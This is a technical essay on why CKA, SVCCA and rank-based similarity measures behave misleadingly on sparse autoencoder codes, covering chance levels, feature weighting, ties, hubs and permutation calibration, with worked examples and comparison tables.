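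In trained image models from two families, DINOv2 and AugReg, the score that a pair of models had to exceed to count as more similar than chance rose with their combined width, with a correlation of 0.88. The models within each family differ mainly in width, and all comparisons used the same 1,024 images.

### What unbiased CKA corrects

Unbiased CKA excludes the diagonal, which removes the 4.1 million that produced the score of 0.94. For the same two unrelated SAEs, it averages about zero and typically deviates from zero by √2/n, or 0.0014 for 1,000 inputs. This corrects for chance agreement, but CKA has other problems on sparse codes.

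Statisticians made a similar correction to the RV coefficient well before CKA became popular. Josse and Holmes describe simulations in which Smilde and colleagues gradually increased the correlation between two initially unrelated tables. The ordinary coefficient rose only from 0.85 to 0.99, while a version without the diagonal ranged from 0 to 1.

Unbiased CKA still has some bias. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. The numerator and the two terms under the square root can each be estimated without bias, but the ratio of those estimates is biased. Chun and colleagues had the same problem estimating effective dimension, which is also a ratio, and found that the remaining bias is generally negligible compared with the bias the correction removes.

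Xiong and colleagues identify another source of upward bias, which arises when the available neurons are only a sample from a larger population. Each neuron's agreement with itself then inflates the terms in the denominator. Neuroscientists face this bias because they can record only some of the cells in a brain region. It does not arise for an SAE if the question is only about the features that SAE has learned, since all of them are available. Treating those features as a sample from a larger set of possible features would require correcting for this bias too.

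### Common features outweigh rare ones

With the chance level gone, what remains is the question of what unbiased CKA measures. Suppose that the features in each set are independent of one another, and that some of them are shared, meaning that both SAEs have a feature that fires identically. In a large sample, with v_j for the variance of feature j and the same list of variances in both sets,

CKA = (sum of v_j² over the shared features) / (sum of v_j² over all features)

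Each feature therefore counts in proportion to its squared variance. For an on-off feature with a low firing rate p, this weight is close to p² because CKA compares similarities between pairs of inputs, and the feature makes two inputs similar only if it fires on both, which happens for a fraction p² of pairs.

A feature that fires on 10% of inputs has a variance of 0.09 and a weight of 0.0081. A feature that fires on 0.1% of inputs has a variance of about 0.001 and a weight of about 0.000001. The common feature counts as much as about 8,100 rare ones.

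Suppose two SAEs each have one common feature, which fires on 10% of inputs, and 8,000 rare features, which each fire on 0.1%. Their unbiased CKA is 0.50 if they share all the rare features but not the common one, and it is also 0.50 if they share only the common one.

| What the two sets share | Share of features | Share of variance | Unbiased CKA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 8,000 rare features | 99.99% | 98.9% | 0.50 |
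| The one common feature | 0.01% | 1.1% | 0.50 |

An average input activates eight of the rare features, while only one input in ten activates the common one. Most people asking whether two models have the same features would call the first pair nearly identical and the second almost entirely different. Ordinary CKA has the same weighting, plus the chance level. Neighbour overlap has no such fixed weights, because a feature matters only if it affects which inputs are nearest.

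Much of this comes from the squaring. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) analyses how perturbing a single direction of variance affects several measures. CKA depends on the square of that direction's variance, whereas a related measure, normalised Bures similarity, depends on the variance itself. In the example above, the Bures measure would be 0.99 for the first pair and 0.01 for the second, given enough inputs.

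Kang and colleagues' eigenvalue formula applies the same squaring to dense activations. In sparse codes, however, the variances follow the firing rates, which can differ by several orders of magnitude. Bangachev and colleagues kept features with firing rates between 0.001% and 10%. If features have the same strength when they fire, one at the upper limit has as much weight as 81 million at the lower limit, although the dictionary has only 16,384 features.

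Firing strength has an even steeper effect. Doubling a feature's activations multiplies its variance by four and its weight in CKA by 16. A CKA score on sparse codes therefore depends heavily on how the SAE scales its features.

The values of 0.50 also depend on the features being independent. If the 8,000 rare features always fired in groups of ten, they would act as 800 directions, each with ten times the variance and 100 times the weight of a single rare feature. Sharing the rare features would give a score of 0.91, and sharing only the common feature would give 0.09. An SAE can therefore give an attribute more weight by representing it with several features that fire together, without holding any more information about it.

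Whether the weighting is a fault depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A feature that fires on 10% of inputs affects the similarity of 10,000 times as many pairs of inputs as one that fires on 0.1%, so it is fair to give it more weight when measuring whether two models represent the same inputs as similar overall. But researchers who train SAEs usually want to know how much of a dictionary two models share, and the weighting is a poor basis for measuring that.

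One remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation before comparing. Josse and Holmes point out that every feature then has the same variance and the numerator becomes a sum of squared correlations, so this scaling can change what the coefficient measures. In the example, the first pair of SAEs would then score 0.9999 and the second 0.0001.

But standardising creates other problems. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, a feature with a firing rate of 0.1% fires about once. If two unrelated features each fire once, by chance on the same input, their correlation is 1. After standardising, such coincidences count as much as a well-measured correlation between two common features. Unbiased CKA corrects for them on average, but they make any single score noisier. In ordinary CKA, standardising also raises the chance level, because it spreads the variance more evenly across features. For these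 8,001 features and 1,000 inputs, it would rise from 0.80 to 0.89.

### SVCCA with a fixed number of directions

If SVCCA keeps only a few directions, it largely avoids the chance agreement that affects CKA. Suppose it keeps p directions from each of two unrelated representations. Bavaud's formula applies here too, since p equally weighted directions have an effective dimension of p. The average squared correlation is then

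√(p · p) / (n − 1) = p / (n − 1)

For 1,000 inputs, the chance level of the mean squared correlation is 0.01 with 10 directions and 0.10 with 100, the two settings that Bangachev and colleagues used. Averaging the correlations instead of their squares raises the chance levels to about 0.08 and 0.27. The formula does not include the number of features, and Gröger and colleagues likewise found that SVCCA with a small, fixed number of directions is largely insensitive to width.

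Keeping only the leading directions can discard nearly all of a sparse code's variance. If 16,384 independent features fire equally often, any ten directions hold 0.06% of the true variance, and any hundred hold 0.6%. Chun and colleagues cite earlier work on neural data in which a number of leading directions equal to the effective dimension typically explained 70 to 80% of the variance. By that standard, ten directions are suitable for a representation with an effective dimension of about ten, but sparse codes may have an effective dimension in the thousands.

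With so little variance in any one direction, the leading directions can also depend on which inputs happen to be sampled. Kang and colleagues describe a result from random matrix theory, the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, for data in which one direction has more variance than all the others. If its variance is above a threshold, the leading direction found in a sample points roughly the same way. Below the threshold, the sample's leading direction is a mixture of all the directions and is almost unrelated to the true one. They apply the result to samples of neurons, but it also applies to samples of inputs. With D features and n inputs, the threshold is 1 + √(D/n) times the variance of the other directions.

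For 16,384 features and 1,000 inputs, that factor is about five. If the features fire independently and equally often, no direction exceeds it, so the ten leading directions of each SAE are arbitrary mixtures of thousands of features. Even two SAEs that share half their features need not have similar leading directions.

When firing rates are uneven, the leading directions follow the most common features. In the earlier example, 100 features fire on 10% of inputs and 16,284 fire on 0.33%. The common features each have 27 times the variance of the others, well above the threshold. Together they hold 14% of the variance, and in a large sample they make up the 100 leading directions. SVCCA with 100 directions therefore measures only whether these 100 features match. With 10 directions, it depends on some part of the 100, and which part depends partly on the sample.

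The next table compares the measures on two SAEs of this kind. The unbiased CKA and SVCCA values are for large samples, and the ordinary CKA values come from the formula for partly similar representations with 1,000 inputs.

| What the two sets share | Share of variance | Ordinary CKA, 1,000 inputs | Unbiased CKA | SVCCA, 100 directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
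| The 16,284 rarer features | 86% | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0 |
| The 100 common features | 14% | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1 |

SVCCA gives a perfect score to two sets that differ in more than 99% of their features, and a score of zero to two sets that share more than 99%. Unbiased CKA also scores the mostly different pair above the mostly shared pair, but by a smaller margin. Ordinary CKA ranks the three cases in the same order as unbiased CKA, but its scores are all high and close together, so all three cases look like strong agreement.

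Removing the most common features, as Bangachev and colleagues did with those above the 10% limit, does not solve the problem, because the features just below the limit then dominate. The same would happen at any other limit, as long as the remaining firing rates were uneven.

### SVCCA with a variance cut

Raghu and colleagues' original cut, at 99% of the variance, avoids discarding most of the code, but on a small sample of sparse codes it keeps almost every direction. A sample of 1,000 inputs has at most 999 directions with any variance. For evenly firing codes with 16,384 features, these variances are all within about 60% of their average, so it takes roughly 980 directions to reach 99%.

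SVCCA then compares two sets of 980 directions inside a space of only 999. Two such sets must overlap in at least

980 + 980 − 999 = 961

dimensions, in the same way that two planes through the origin in ordinary three-dimensional space must share a line. The correlation along each shared dimension is exactly 1. The average correlation is therefore at least 961/980, or 0.98, for any two code tables of this kind. SVCCA then fails in nearly the same way as plain CCA. Having 100 common features among the 16,384 barely changes the count, because the other features still spread their variance over all the remaining directions.

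Using more inputs lowers the chance level of the average squared correlation, p/(n − 1). With 100,000 inputs, the evenly firing codes need about 16,000 directions to reach 99% of the variance, and the chance level falls to 0.16. That is tolerable, but the calculation now involves thousands of directions, many of which represent rare features that fire on few inputs even in this large a sample.

The way the correlations are averaged can hide the problem. Gröger and colleagues report that the average correlation in plain CCA peaks when the number of features, d, is close to the number of inputs, n, and then falls roughly in proportion to n/d as the representations get wider. Adding up the n − 1 perfect correlations and dividing by d would produce such a fall. For 1,000 inputs and 16,384 features, 999 perfect correlations would give an average of 0.06, which looks like a lack of agreement. Dividing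 instead by the number of correlations that can differ from zero gives 1, but neither average indicates whether the features match.

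## Simulations in which the true similarity is known

According to the chance-level formula, two unrelated SAEs score 0.94 on ordinary CKA with 1,000 inputs. Researchers can check such predictions by generating data with a known similarity. Most researchers who tested CKA this way used dense data with both positive and negative entries, so applying their results to sparse codes needs justification.

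### Random matrices of increasing width

In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe filled a table of 1,024 rows (the inputs) and 1,024 columns (the features) with independent standard normal numbers. They compared it with other random tables that had the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. These tables were all independent of the first, so the true similarity was always zero. Ordinary CKA rose as the second table got wider, while unbiased CKA stayed at zero.

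The chance-level formula gives 0.07 for 10 columns, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.71 for 250,000. In this design the score cannot go much above 0.71, because the first table has only as many columns as rows. The score approaches 1 only when both tables have many more columns than rows, as tables from two SAEs usually do.

Murphy and colleagues also compared brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 pictures with the activations of two image networks. They then shuffled the rows of the brain data, so that each picture's network activations were paired with the brain response to a different picture. Ordinary CKA fell only slightly in the early visual areas and hardly changed in one later area, while unbiased CKA dropped to zero.

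When they replaced the scans with random noise of the same shape, ordinary CKA differed from its value for shuffled scans, even when the noise matched the mean and spread of every measurement. They suggested that ordinary CKA responds partly to a general pattern in brain data. A simpler explanation is that the noise has a higher effective dimension, which raises the CKA expected by chance. Measurements from nearby points in the brain are correlated, and shuffling the rows keeps those correlations. Independent noise has no such correlations, so it varies in more directions. For the same reason, random noise is a poor baseline for SAE features that tend to fire together, and shuffling the actual codes is better.

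### Independent data with heavier tails

Gröger and colleagues ran a broader test, with 128 to 4,096 samples and 128 to 2,048 dimensions. They drew both tables independently from a Gaussian distribution or a heavier-tailed one (Laplace or Student-t). The raw scores depended strongly on the measure.

| Measure | Raw score for unrelated data |
| --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | Rises with the ratio of dimensions to samples, approaching 0.8 in one comparison |
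| Plain CCA, average correlation | Highest when dimensions and samples are about equal |
| SVCCA with a fixed number of directions | Hardly changes with width |
| Representational similarity analysis, with ranked distances | Close to zero |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | Below 0.1 in the same comparison as CKA |

The chance-level formula gives 0.80 for CKA when there are four times as many dimensions as samples. The simulation's settings allow ratios up to 16, which is about the ratio for an SAE with 16,384 features and 1,000 inputs. It therefore covers the relevant ratios, but it does not use non-negative sparse features.

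Heavy tails lowered raw CKA only marginally compared with Gaussian data. This is somewhat reassuring, since sparse features have heavy tails too. Kurtosis, a common measure of tail weight, is 3 for a Gaussian, 6 for a Laplace distribution, about 250 for an on-off feature that fires on 0.4% of inputs, and infinite for the Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom that Gröger and colleagues used. But the Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t distributions are all symmetric around zero and practically never produce an exact zero. Gröger and colleagues mention sparsity as a common property of real activations but did not simulate it.

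Chance levels depend on the effective dimensions of the two code tables, not on the distribution, so this gap matters less for them.

In a second set of simulations, Gröger and colleagues added a shared signal to both tables and varied the noise. Raw scores stayed at around 0.4 to 0.6 even when noise completely buried the signal, but fell to nearly zero after permutation calibration. On unrelated data, the calibrated scores falsely indicated similarity in at most 5% of cases, as intended, and the detection rate rose quickly once a real signal was present. Signals spread over ten directions remained detectable at higher noise levels than signals in a single direction.

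### How permutation calibration works

Permutation calibration compares a score with the scores that the same two tables get when their inputs no longer match.

1. Compute the score s with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table, leave the other alone, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times.
3. Sort all K + 1 scores from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the score at position 0.95 × (K + 1), rounded up.
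4. Rescale the original score:

s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0 )

s_max is the highest possible score (1 for CKA). With K = 200, the threshold is the 191st lowest of 201 scores, so the real pairing gets a positive result only if it ranks in the top ten.

Suppose the threshold is 0.94 and the raw CKA is 0.97. The calibrated score is

(0.97 − 0.94) / (1 − 0.94) = 0.50

Calibration maps raw scores up to 0.94 to 0, 0.96 to 0.33, and 1 to 1. A raw score rounded to 0.97 could be anything from 0.965 to 0.975, which corresponds to calibrated scores from 0.42 to 0.58. Papers that report raw CKA on sparse codes should therefore give at least three decimals.

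If the threshold equals the chance level, a calibrated score of 0.50 estimates a true CKA of 0.50, because rescaling undoes the inflation in the earlier formula for partly similar sets. In simulations with 1,024 inputs, Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA closely matched unbiased CKA. Calibration therefore adds little for someone who already uses unbiased CKA, but it is more useful for measures that have no unbiased formula, such as SVCCA and neighbour overlap.

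They also tried other ways of using the shuffled scores. Subtracting their mean worked, but z-scores, which also divide by the standard deviation, could be misleading for CKA when there were many more dimensions than samples. The standard deviation calculated earlier for evenly firing codes is so small that a z-score of 100 would mean a difference of 0.01 in raw CKA.

Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. This takes little compute for CKA because shuffling only rearranges the Gram matrix. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds. SVCCA needs more compute because part of the calculation has to run again after each shuffle.

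In simulated models made of pure noise, the highest CKA over all pairs of layers was greater with 128 layers than with two, so researchers who report the best match among many layers need to include that search in the baseline. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores. For all its measures, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* corrects this by applying the same shuffle to every layer of one model, taking the maximum over all pairs, and building the threshold from these maxima over repeated shuffles. Anyone who trains several SAEs per model and reports the best-matching pair would also need this correction.

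### What shuffling corrects and what it leaves

Shuffling moves whole rows, so each code keeps the same active features at the same strengths, and features that fire together still do. The shuffled tables are therefore non-negative and exactly as sparse as the originals, and the baseline includes any agreement that comes from these properties alone.

Shuffled codes also keep whatever structure training gave them, which largely meets the objection of Bangachev and colleagues to arguing from random matrices.

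The method assumes that any input could be swapped with any other if the two sets were unrelated. This assumption fails when inputs come in groups, such as several captions of one picture or many words from one document. For grouped inputs, Gröger and colleagues advise using only shuffles that preserve the grouping.

Calibrating against a shuffled baseline does not remove similarity that depends on how the inputs are paired, even if that similarity has nothing to do with which features fire. In the earlier example of rectified Gaussian data, two models shared only the overall strength of each input and had a CKA of 0.84. Shuffling breaks the match between strong inputs in the two models, so the baseline is low and the calibrated score stays close to 0.84.

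Calibration also leaves the weight of common features unchanged. In the earlier example with 100 common and 16,284 rarer features, it lowers the ordinary CKA scores to about the level of the unbiased ones. This corrects the baseline, but a pair that shares only the common features still scores far higher than a pair that shares only the rarer ones.

Calibration cannot correct some measures. Plain CCA gives wide code tables a perfect score whether or not they are shuffled, so the threshold is 1 and the calibration formula gives zero divided by zero. SVCCA with a 99% variance cut is nearly as bad on 1,000 inputs with evenly firing features.

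### Simulations with sparse features

Neither Murphy and colleagues nor Gröger and colleagues sampled sparse, non-negative data. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) did in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, but they made the data dense before measuring CKA. They wanted to know how superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, impairs comparisons.

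They started with 1,000 features, drew a random value between 0 and 1 for each, and kept only the k largest values for every input. To simulate two networks that had the same features but stored them differently, they multiplied these sparse codes by two independent random matrices, which compressed them into m simulated neurons each. They then computed linear CKA between the two sets of neurons. The result followed a simple formula,

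CKA ≈ m / (m + 998)

With k = 64 and 176 neurons, this gives a similarity of 0.15, although the two networks have exactly the same features. Theory suggests that one can still recover the features at roughly these values.

In another simulation, Liu and colleagues varied the share of features that two networks had in common from 70% to 100%. Pairs that shared fewer features sometimes scored higher than more compressed pairs that shared all of them. With 50 of 1,000 features active, extending their derivation gives a score of 0.20 for networks with 150 and 450 neurons that share every feature, and 0.22 for networks with 450 neurons each that share 70%.

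Kang and colleagues found the same kind of error in an image network. They compared a layer with smaller random projections of itself, and CKA fell as the projections got smaller. With dense data, CKA can therefore be too low when there are too few neurons and too high when there are too few inputs.

Two random projections of the same input can also be truly similar. Gröger and colleagues passed the same Gaussian inputs through two unrelated random networks, treated any measured similarity as spurious, and obtained calibrated CKA scores of zero. But by Liu and colleagues' formula, the true CKA between two random linear maps of the same input is positive unless the input has far more dimensions than the output. Zero is therefore the right score for linear maps only if the inputs were very high-dimensional.

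Liu and colleagues conclude that researchers interested in shared features should compare features rather than neurons. This is sensible, but it makes the choice of measure for sparse codes more important. They did not test CKA on the codes, and they used linear regression for codes obtained from SAEs.

Their data would also have been an easy case for CKA. With 50 of 1,000 features active, all active values lie between about 0.95 and 1, and every feature fires equally often, so no feature outweighs another. A pair that shares 70% of its features should have an unbiased CKA of 0.70, according to the formula for shared features.

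*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* compares sparse codes with each other, but does not use CKA. Its simulated data have 64 features, each active on 10% of inputs with a strength between 0 and 1. The experiment trained pairs of small networks on these data, trained an SAE on each network, and matched the features of the two SAEs by their correlations. With 32 neurons per network, both networks represented nearly all 64 features, and the matching score was close to the correct value of 1. With 16 neurons, matching and linear regression disagreed about the benefit of using SAEs. The matching score was much higher for SAE features than for neurons, but the linear regression score was lower.

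Chance similarity would have hardly inflated CKA in this experiment, because it had only 64 features and about two million test inputs. A simulation needs far more features relative to its number of inputs to reproduce the problem that occurs with real SAEs.

Rank-based measures can also be checked against a known answer. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of simple linear networks on separate noisy samples and derived how well the neighbours in one network should predict those in the other. Simulations agreed with the theory. They avoided CKA and SVCCA because these measure linear correspondences, whereas Bangachev and colleagues object to them for a different reason. Umar and Laio's networks were dense, so the results do not show how rank-based measures behave on sparse codes.

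### A simulation that would settle the question

The evidence against CKA and SVCCA on sparse codes therefore still comes mainly from their formulas. A direct test would be to generate two tables of sparse codes that share a known fraction of their features and have realistic firing rates.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) already provides much of what these simulations need: synthetic data with known features, built for evaluating SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a version with 16,384 features, each with its own firing rate. Some of the features form a hierarchy, as "terrier" and "dog" would.

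Drawing the codes directly would be better than training SAEs on simulated data, because an SAE may not find the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with 3,200 known features, about 20 active at a time. Three types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. If a measure gave two such SAEs a low similarity score, nobody could tell whether the measure or the training was at fault.

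The first table would contain codes for 16,384 features. The second would copy a chosen share of those features and replace the rest with new, independent ones with the same firing rates. The choice of copied features would matter, so the simulation should try the most common, the rarest and a random selection. It should also use several sample sizes, since chance levels are very different for 1,000 and 100,000 inputs.

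Two controls would separate the causes that Bangachev and colleagues name. The first would keep the codes sparse but give every active entry a random sign, using the same signs in both tables for shared features. The second would use dense, signed data with the same effective dimension. If CKA is about the same for the original data and both controls, the large number of directions causes its high chance level, and neither non-negativity nor sparsity matters by itself. The formulas predict this outcome, except when inputs also differ in overall strength.

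The formulas predict the following for codes with 100 features that fire on 10% of inputs and 16,284 that fire on 0.33%. In each row, the two tables share exactly half of their features.

| Which half the tables share | Ordinary CKA, 1,000 inputs | Unbiased or calibrated CKA | SVCCA, 100 directions, large sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rarest | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0 |
| A random half | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
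| The most common | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1 |

These values assume that features fire independently. A simulation with a hierarchy of features would show how much the values change when features depend on each other. Neighbour overlap and edit distance have no comparable formula for partly shared sparse codes, so their values would have to come from simulation.

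## Rank-based measures: what they avoid and where they fail

Neighbour overlap does have a simple formula for its chance level. Take two unrelated representations of n inputs and look at a single input. Each representation gives it a list of k neighbours from the other n − 1 inputs. The second list is in effect a random draw, so each entry of the first list appears in it with probability k/(n − 1). Averaging over entries and inputs gives

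chance level of neighbour overlap = k / (n − 1)

With 10 neighbours and 1,000 inputs, the chance level is 0.01. Gröger and colleagues prove that it doesn't depend on the number of features. Replacing 768 dense features with 16,384 sparse ones therefore leaves it at 0.01, whereas the chance level of ordinary CKA can rise to 0.94.

Neighbour overlap also ignores any change that keeps similarities in the same order, such as the one that a rectified random layer makes.

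This second protection is limited because an SAE does not transform all similarities by a single increasing function. Two pairs of inputs may have the same cosine similarity in the dense activations, yet one pair may share five SAE features and the other none. The order of similarities between codes can therefore differ from the order in the dense activations, and neighbour overlap depends on that order.

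### Common and rare features

Neighbour overlap does well on the earlier example of two SAEs with one common feature and 8,000 rare ones. The SAEs' unbiased CKA was 0.50 whether they shared all the rare features or only the common one. One can estimate the neighbour overlap by counting, given 1,000 inputs, on-off features, cosine similarity and ten neighbours.

An average input activates eight rare features. Each fires on about one of the other 999 inputs, so the input shares a rare feature with about eight others, which fill most of its list.

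Suppose the SAEs share the rare features. About 80% of inputs activate neither model's common feature, and these inputs have mostly the same neighbours in both models. The neighbours of the other inputs overlap less, because a common feature adds about 100 candidate neighbours that the other model doesn't have. The average overlap is about 0.6.

If the SAEs share only the common feature, nine in ten inputs never activate it, and the models' lists for those inputs overlap only by chance. For each remaining input, about 100 inputs are candidates for the ten places in its list, and the rare features, which differ between the models, largely determine which ones fill them. The average overlap is about 0.02.

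Two identical SAEs would score only about 0.7 here. Many inputs share a feature with fewer than ten others, so the rest of their ten nearest neighbors have to come from inputs with a similarity of exactly zero. If the program breaks these ties at random, it picks different inputs each time.

### Ties

The proof of the chance level assumes either that all distances from an input differ or that the program breaks ties uniformly at random. Tied distances practically never occur with dense activations, but they are very common with sparse codes because every pair of inputs with no shared feature has a cosine similarity of zero.

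The table gives approximate counts for evenly firing codes with 16,384 features and 1,000 inputs.

| Active features per input | Other inputs sharing at least one feature | Zero-similarity inputs in a list of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 60 | 40 |
| 64 | 220 | 0 |
| 128 | 630 | 0 |

With 32 active features, the setting Bangachev and colleagues used for text models, the overlap score depends heavily on how the software breaks ties. A stable sort keeps tied inputs in their original order, so for every input, in both SAEs, it fills the 40 tied places among the 100 neighbours with whichever tied inputs come first in the dataset. Two unrelated SAEs would then have a 100-neighbour overlap of about 0.4, when the chance level should be 0.1.

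Permutation calibration corrects this only if the program searches for neighbours again after each shuffle. Gröger and colleagues save time by finding the neighbour lists once and relabelling them, which is harmless for dense data. But if the original lists contain ties broken by position, relabelling scatters the false matches and the baseline drops back to about 0.1. The calibrated score of the two unrelated SAEs would then be roughly a third.

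Ties are rarer when some features fire much more often than others. In the earlier example with 100 features that fire on 10% of inputs, an average input shares a feature with about 690 of the 999 others. How much ties matter therefore depends on the SAE, and it's easy to check by counting the neighbours with zero similarity.

Such a count would help explain a result from Bangachev and colleagues, who found that 100-neighbour overlap consistently fell when they moved from dense to sparse features. They attributed the drop to the local nature of the agreement between models, but lists padded with random ties would also lower the overlap.

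Neuroscientists have dealt with ties in representational similarity analysis (RSA). *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili et al., 2014) recommends Kendall's tau-a when a model predicts many equal dissimilarities. Tau-a takes every two pairs of inputs and checks whether both representations order them the same way by dissimilarity. It subtracts the number of disagreements from the number of agreements and divides by the total number of comparisons, including ties.

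In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt and colleagues (2023) warn that the standard Spearman correlation and two versions of Kendall's tau favour tables with tied ranks. They prefer a third version, tau-a, or a Spearman correlation with ties broken at random, whose expected value has a direct formula. The closest parallel to sparse codes is a study of human vision, *Integrative and distinctive coding of visual and conceptual object features*, which used tau-a because many pairs of objects in its tables were rated as completely dissimilar.

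Ties lower the maximum tau-a on sparse codes. With 32 active features and even firing, 94% of pairs tie at zero, so about 88% of comparisons between pairs are ties. Two identical code tables would then have a tau-a of only about 0.12, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing this maximum.

The same approach works for neighbour overlap. If 940 inputs tie for 40 places, each can count as 40/940 of a neighbour. The resulting score equals the average over all ways of breaking the ties. It is reproducible and keeps the chance level at k/(n − 1), but identical tables again score below 1.

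### Activation strength and hubs

Shorter lists mostly avoid zero similarities. An input with 32 active features shares at least one with about 60 other inputs, more than enough to fill a list of ten. But about 58 of those 60 share only one feature with it, so their order depends mainly on how strongly that feature fires.

If two SAEs have features that fire on exactly the same inputs but with unrelated strengths, their 10-neighbour overlap would be between about 0.17 and 0.30, depending on how widely the strengths vary. They vary a lot in the thirty representations that Bangachev and colleagues studied. With 32 of 16,384 features active, the 95th percentile of the non-zero activations was 5 to 18 times the 5th. A pair of inputs that shares one strong feature can therefore rank above a pair that shares many weak ones. Setting every active feature to 1 would remove this dependence on strength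 but create more ties.

Strength matters even more for Euclidean distance between raw codes. *GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, explains why with Pythagoras's theorem. If two vectors are nearly perpendicular, their squared distance is about the sum of their squared lengths, so the shortest vectors are the nearest neighbours of almost everything else. *scikit-hubness* (2019), a software package for measuring and reducing this effect, calls such points hubs and points that appear in no neighbour list antihubs.

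Sparse codes are prone to this because they are nearly perpendicular. In one example, two SAEs have unrelated features and agree only on the overall strength of each input's code. Each code has 64 of 16,384 features active, and strengths vary by 20%. The SAEs' CKA was 0.0004 in a large sample. However, with 1,000 inputs and Euclidean distance on raw codes, their 10-neighbour overlap is about 0.9, because nearly every input has the same ten weak codes as its neighbours in both models. Calibration doesn't help, as with CKA on rectified Gaussian data.

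An ordinal measure can fail badly on data where a cardinal one does not. Scaling every code to unit length fixes this and brings the overlap back to 0.01. Bangachev and colleagues define their measures on unit-length vectors, which avoids the problem.

Some hubs remain after this scaling. An input whose active features are common shares features with more inputs than one with rare features, so it appears in more neighbour lists. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) reports that Radovanović and colleagues attribute hubs to high intrinsic dimension, not to sparsity or skewness. If so, dense data that vary in as many directions would also have hubs. Such data would similarly have the same chance level under CKA.

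Hubs leave the average chance level unchanged but make individual scores less reliable. The variance that Gröger and colleagues derive for one input implies that, for k = 10 and n = 1,000, the overlap score of two unrelated sets has a standard deviation of about 0.001 if the inputs are independent. If all inputs in each set instead have the same ten neighbours, the standard deviation is about 0.03, and the score is usually 0 but is 0.1 or more in about one comparison in ten.

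A related problem is that when all points are almost equally far away, a small amount of noise is likely to change which are closest, as *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) notes. The paper calls hubs that arise only from these near-equal distances "nuisance hubs", since their neighbours need not resemble them in any meaningful way.

### How many neighbours to use

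The number of neighbours determines what the score measures, and its effect depends on the sample. When *Back into Plato's Cave* increased the number of images per class from 1 to 49, the overlap between the models' neighbour lists fell for a fixed number of neighbours, while CKA and RSA stayed stable. When a class contains many similar images, an image's nearest neighbours in two models can belong to the same class but be different images.

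Overlap also stayed stable when the number of neighbours, k, grew with the sample size, n, as k = n/100. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) uses the same rule, and cautions that overlaps measured with different k and n are hard to compare directly.

The rule also suits sparse codes. With 32 features active per input and all features firing equally often, about 6% of the other inputs share a feature with any given input, whatever the sample size. A list containing 1% of the sample therefore rarely has to include inputs with zero similarity. A fixed list of 100 would have to include them in a sample of 1,000, where only about 60 inputs share a feature with the given one, but not in a sample of 10,000, where about 600 do.

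### Ranking or locality?

Two more measures, RSA with a Spearman correlation and CKNNA (CKA restricted to shared neighbours), help show whether the advantages of neighbour overlap come from ranking or from locality. The table compares approximate scores for the SAEs with one common feature and 8,000 rare ones.

| Measure | Uses | Compares | SAEs share the 8,000 rare features | SAEs share the one common feature |
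| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased CKA | Sizes | All pairs | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spearman RSA | Order | All pairs | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | Sizes | Neighbours | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | Order | Neighbours | 0.6 | 0.02 |

Ranking alone does not help here, because any measure that counts all pairs of inputs gives the common feature about as much weight as the 8,000 rare features combined. The common feature makes about 1% of pairs similar, and the rare features together make about 0.8% similar. A local measure uses a separate list of nearest neighbours for each input, and only one input in ten has the common feature. CKNNA handles ties better than neighbour overlap, because a neighbour with zero similarity adds nothing to its score.

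Ranking protects against a few very large similarities and against distortions that preserve the order of similarities. It isn't necessary for a low chance level, since unbiased CKA has one too.

Measures that compare only nearest neighbours can miss changes in how clusters are positioned relative to one another. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) constructs three tight clusters of k points each and moves the third from beside the first to beside the second. Each point's k − 1 nearest neighbours are still the other points in its cluster, so neighbour overlap and CKNNA remain at 1, while two global ordinal measures, TSI and QSI, fall below 1. A neighbour measure could likewise miss a broad feature, such as the difference between photographs and drawings, if finer features already determine every point's nearest neighbours.

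### Evidence from trained models

Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model on 1,024 captioned images. For each measure, they correlated the similarity scores with the language models' capability, before and after permutation calibration. They took the best match over all layers, so they calibrated that maximum. Procrustes, which rotates one representation onto the other and measures the remaining distance, required too much computation to run on every pair.

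| Measure | Pairs of models | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| RV coefficient | 48 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 204 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

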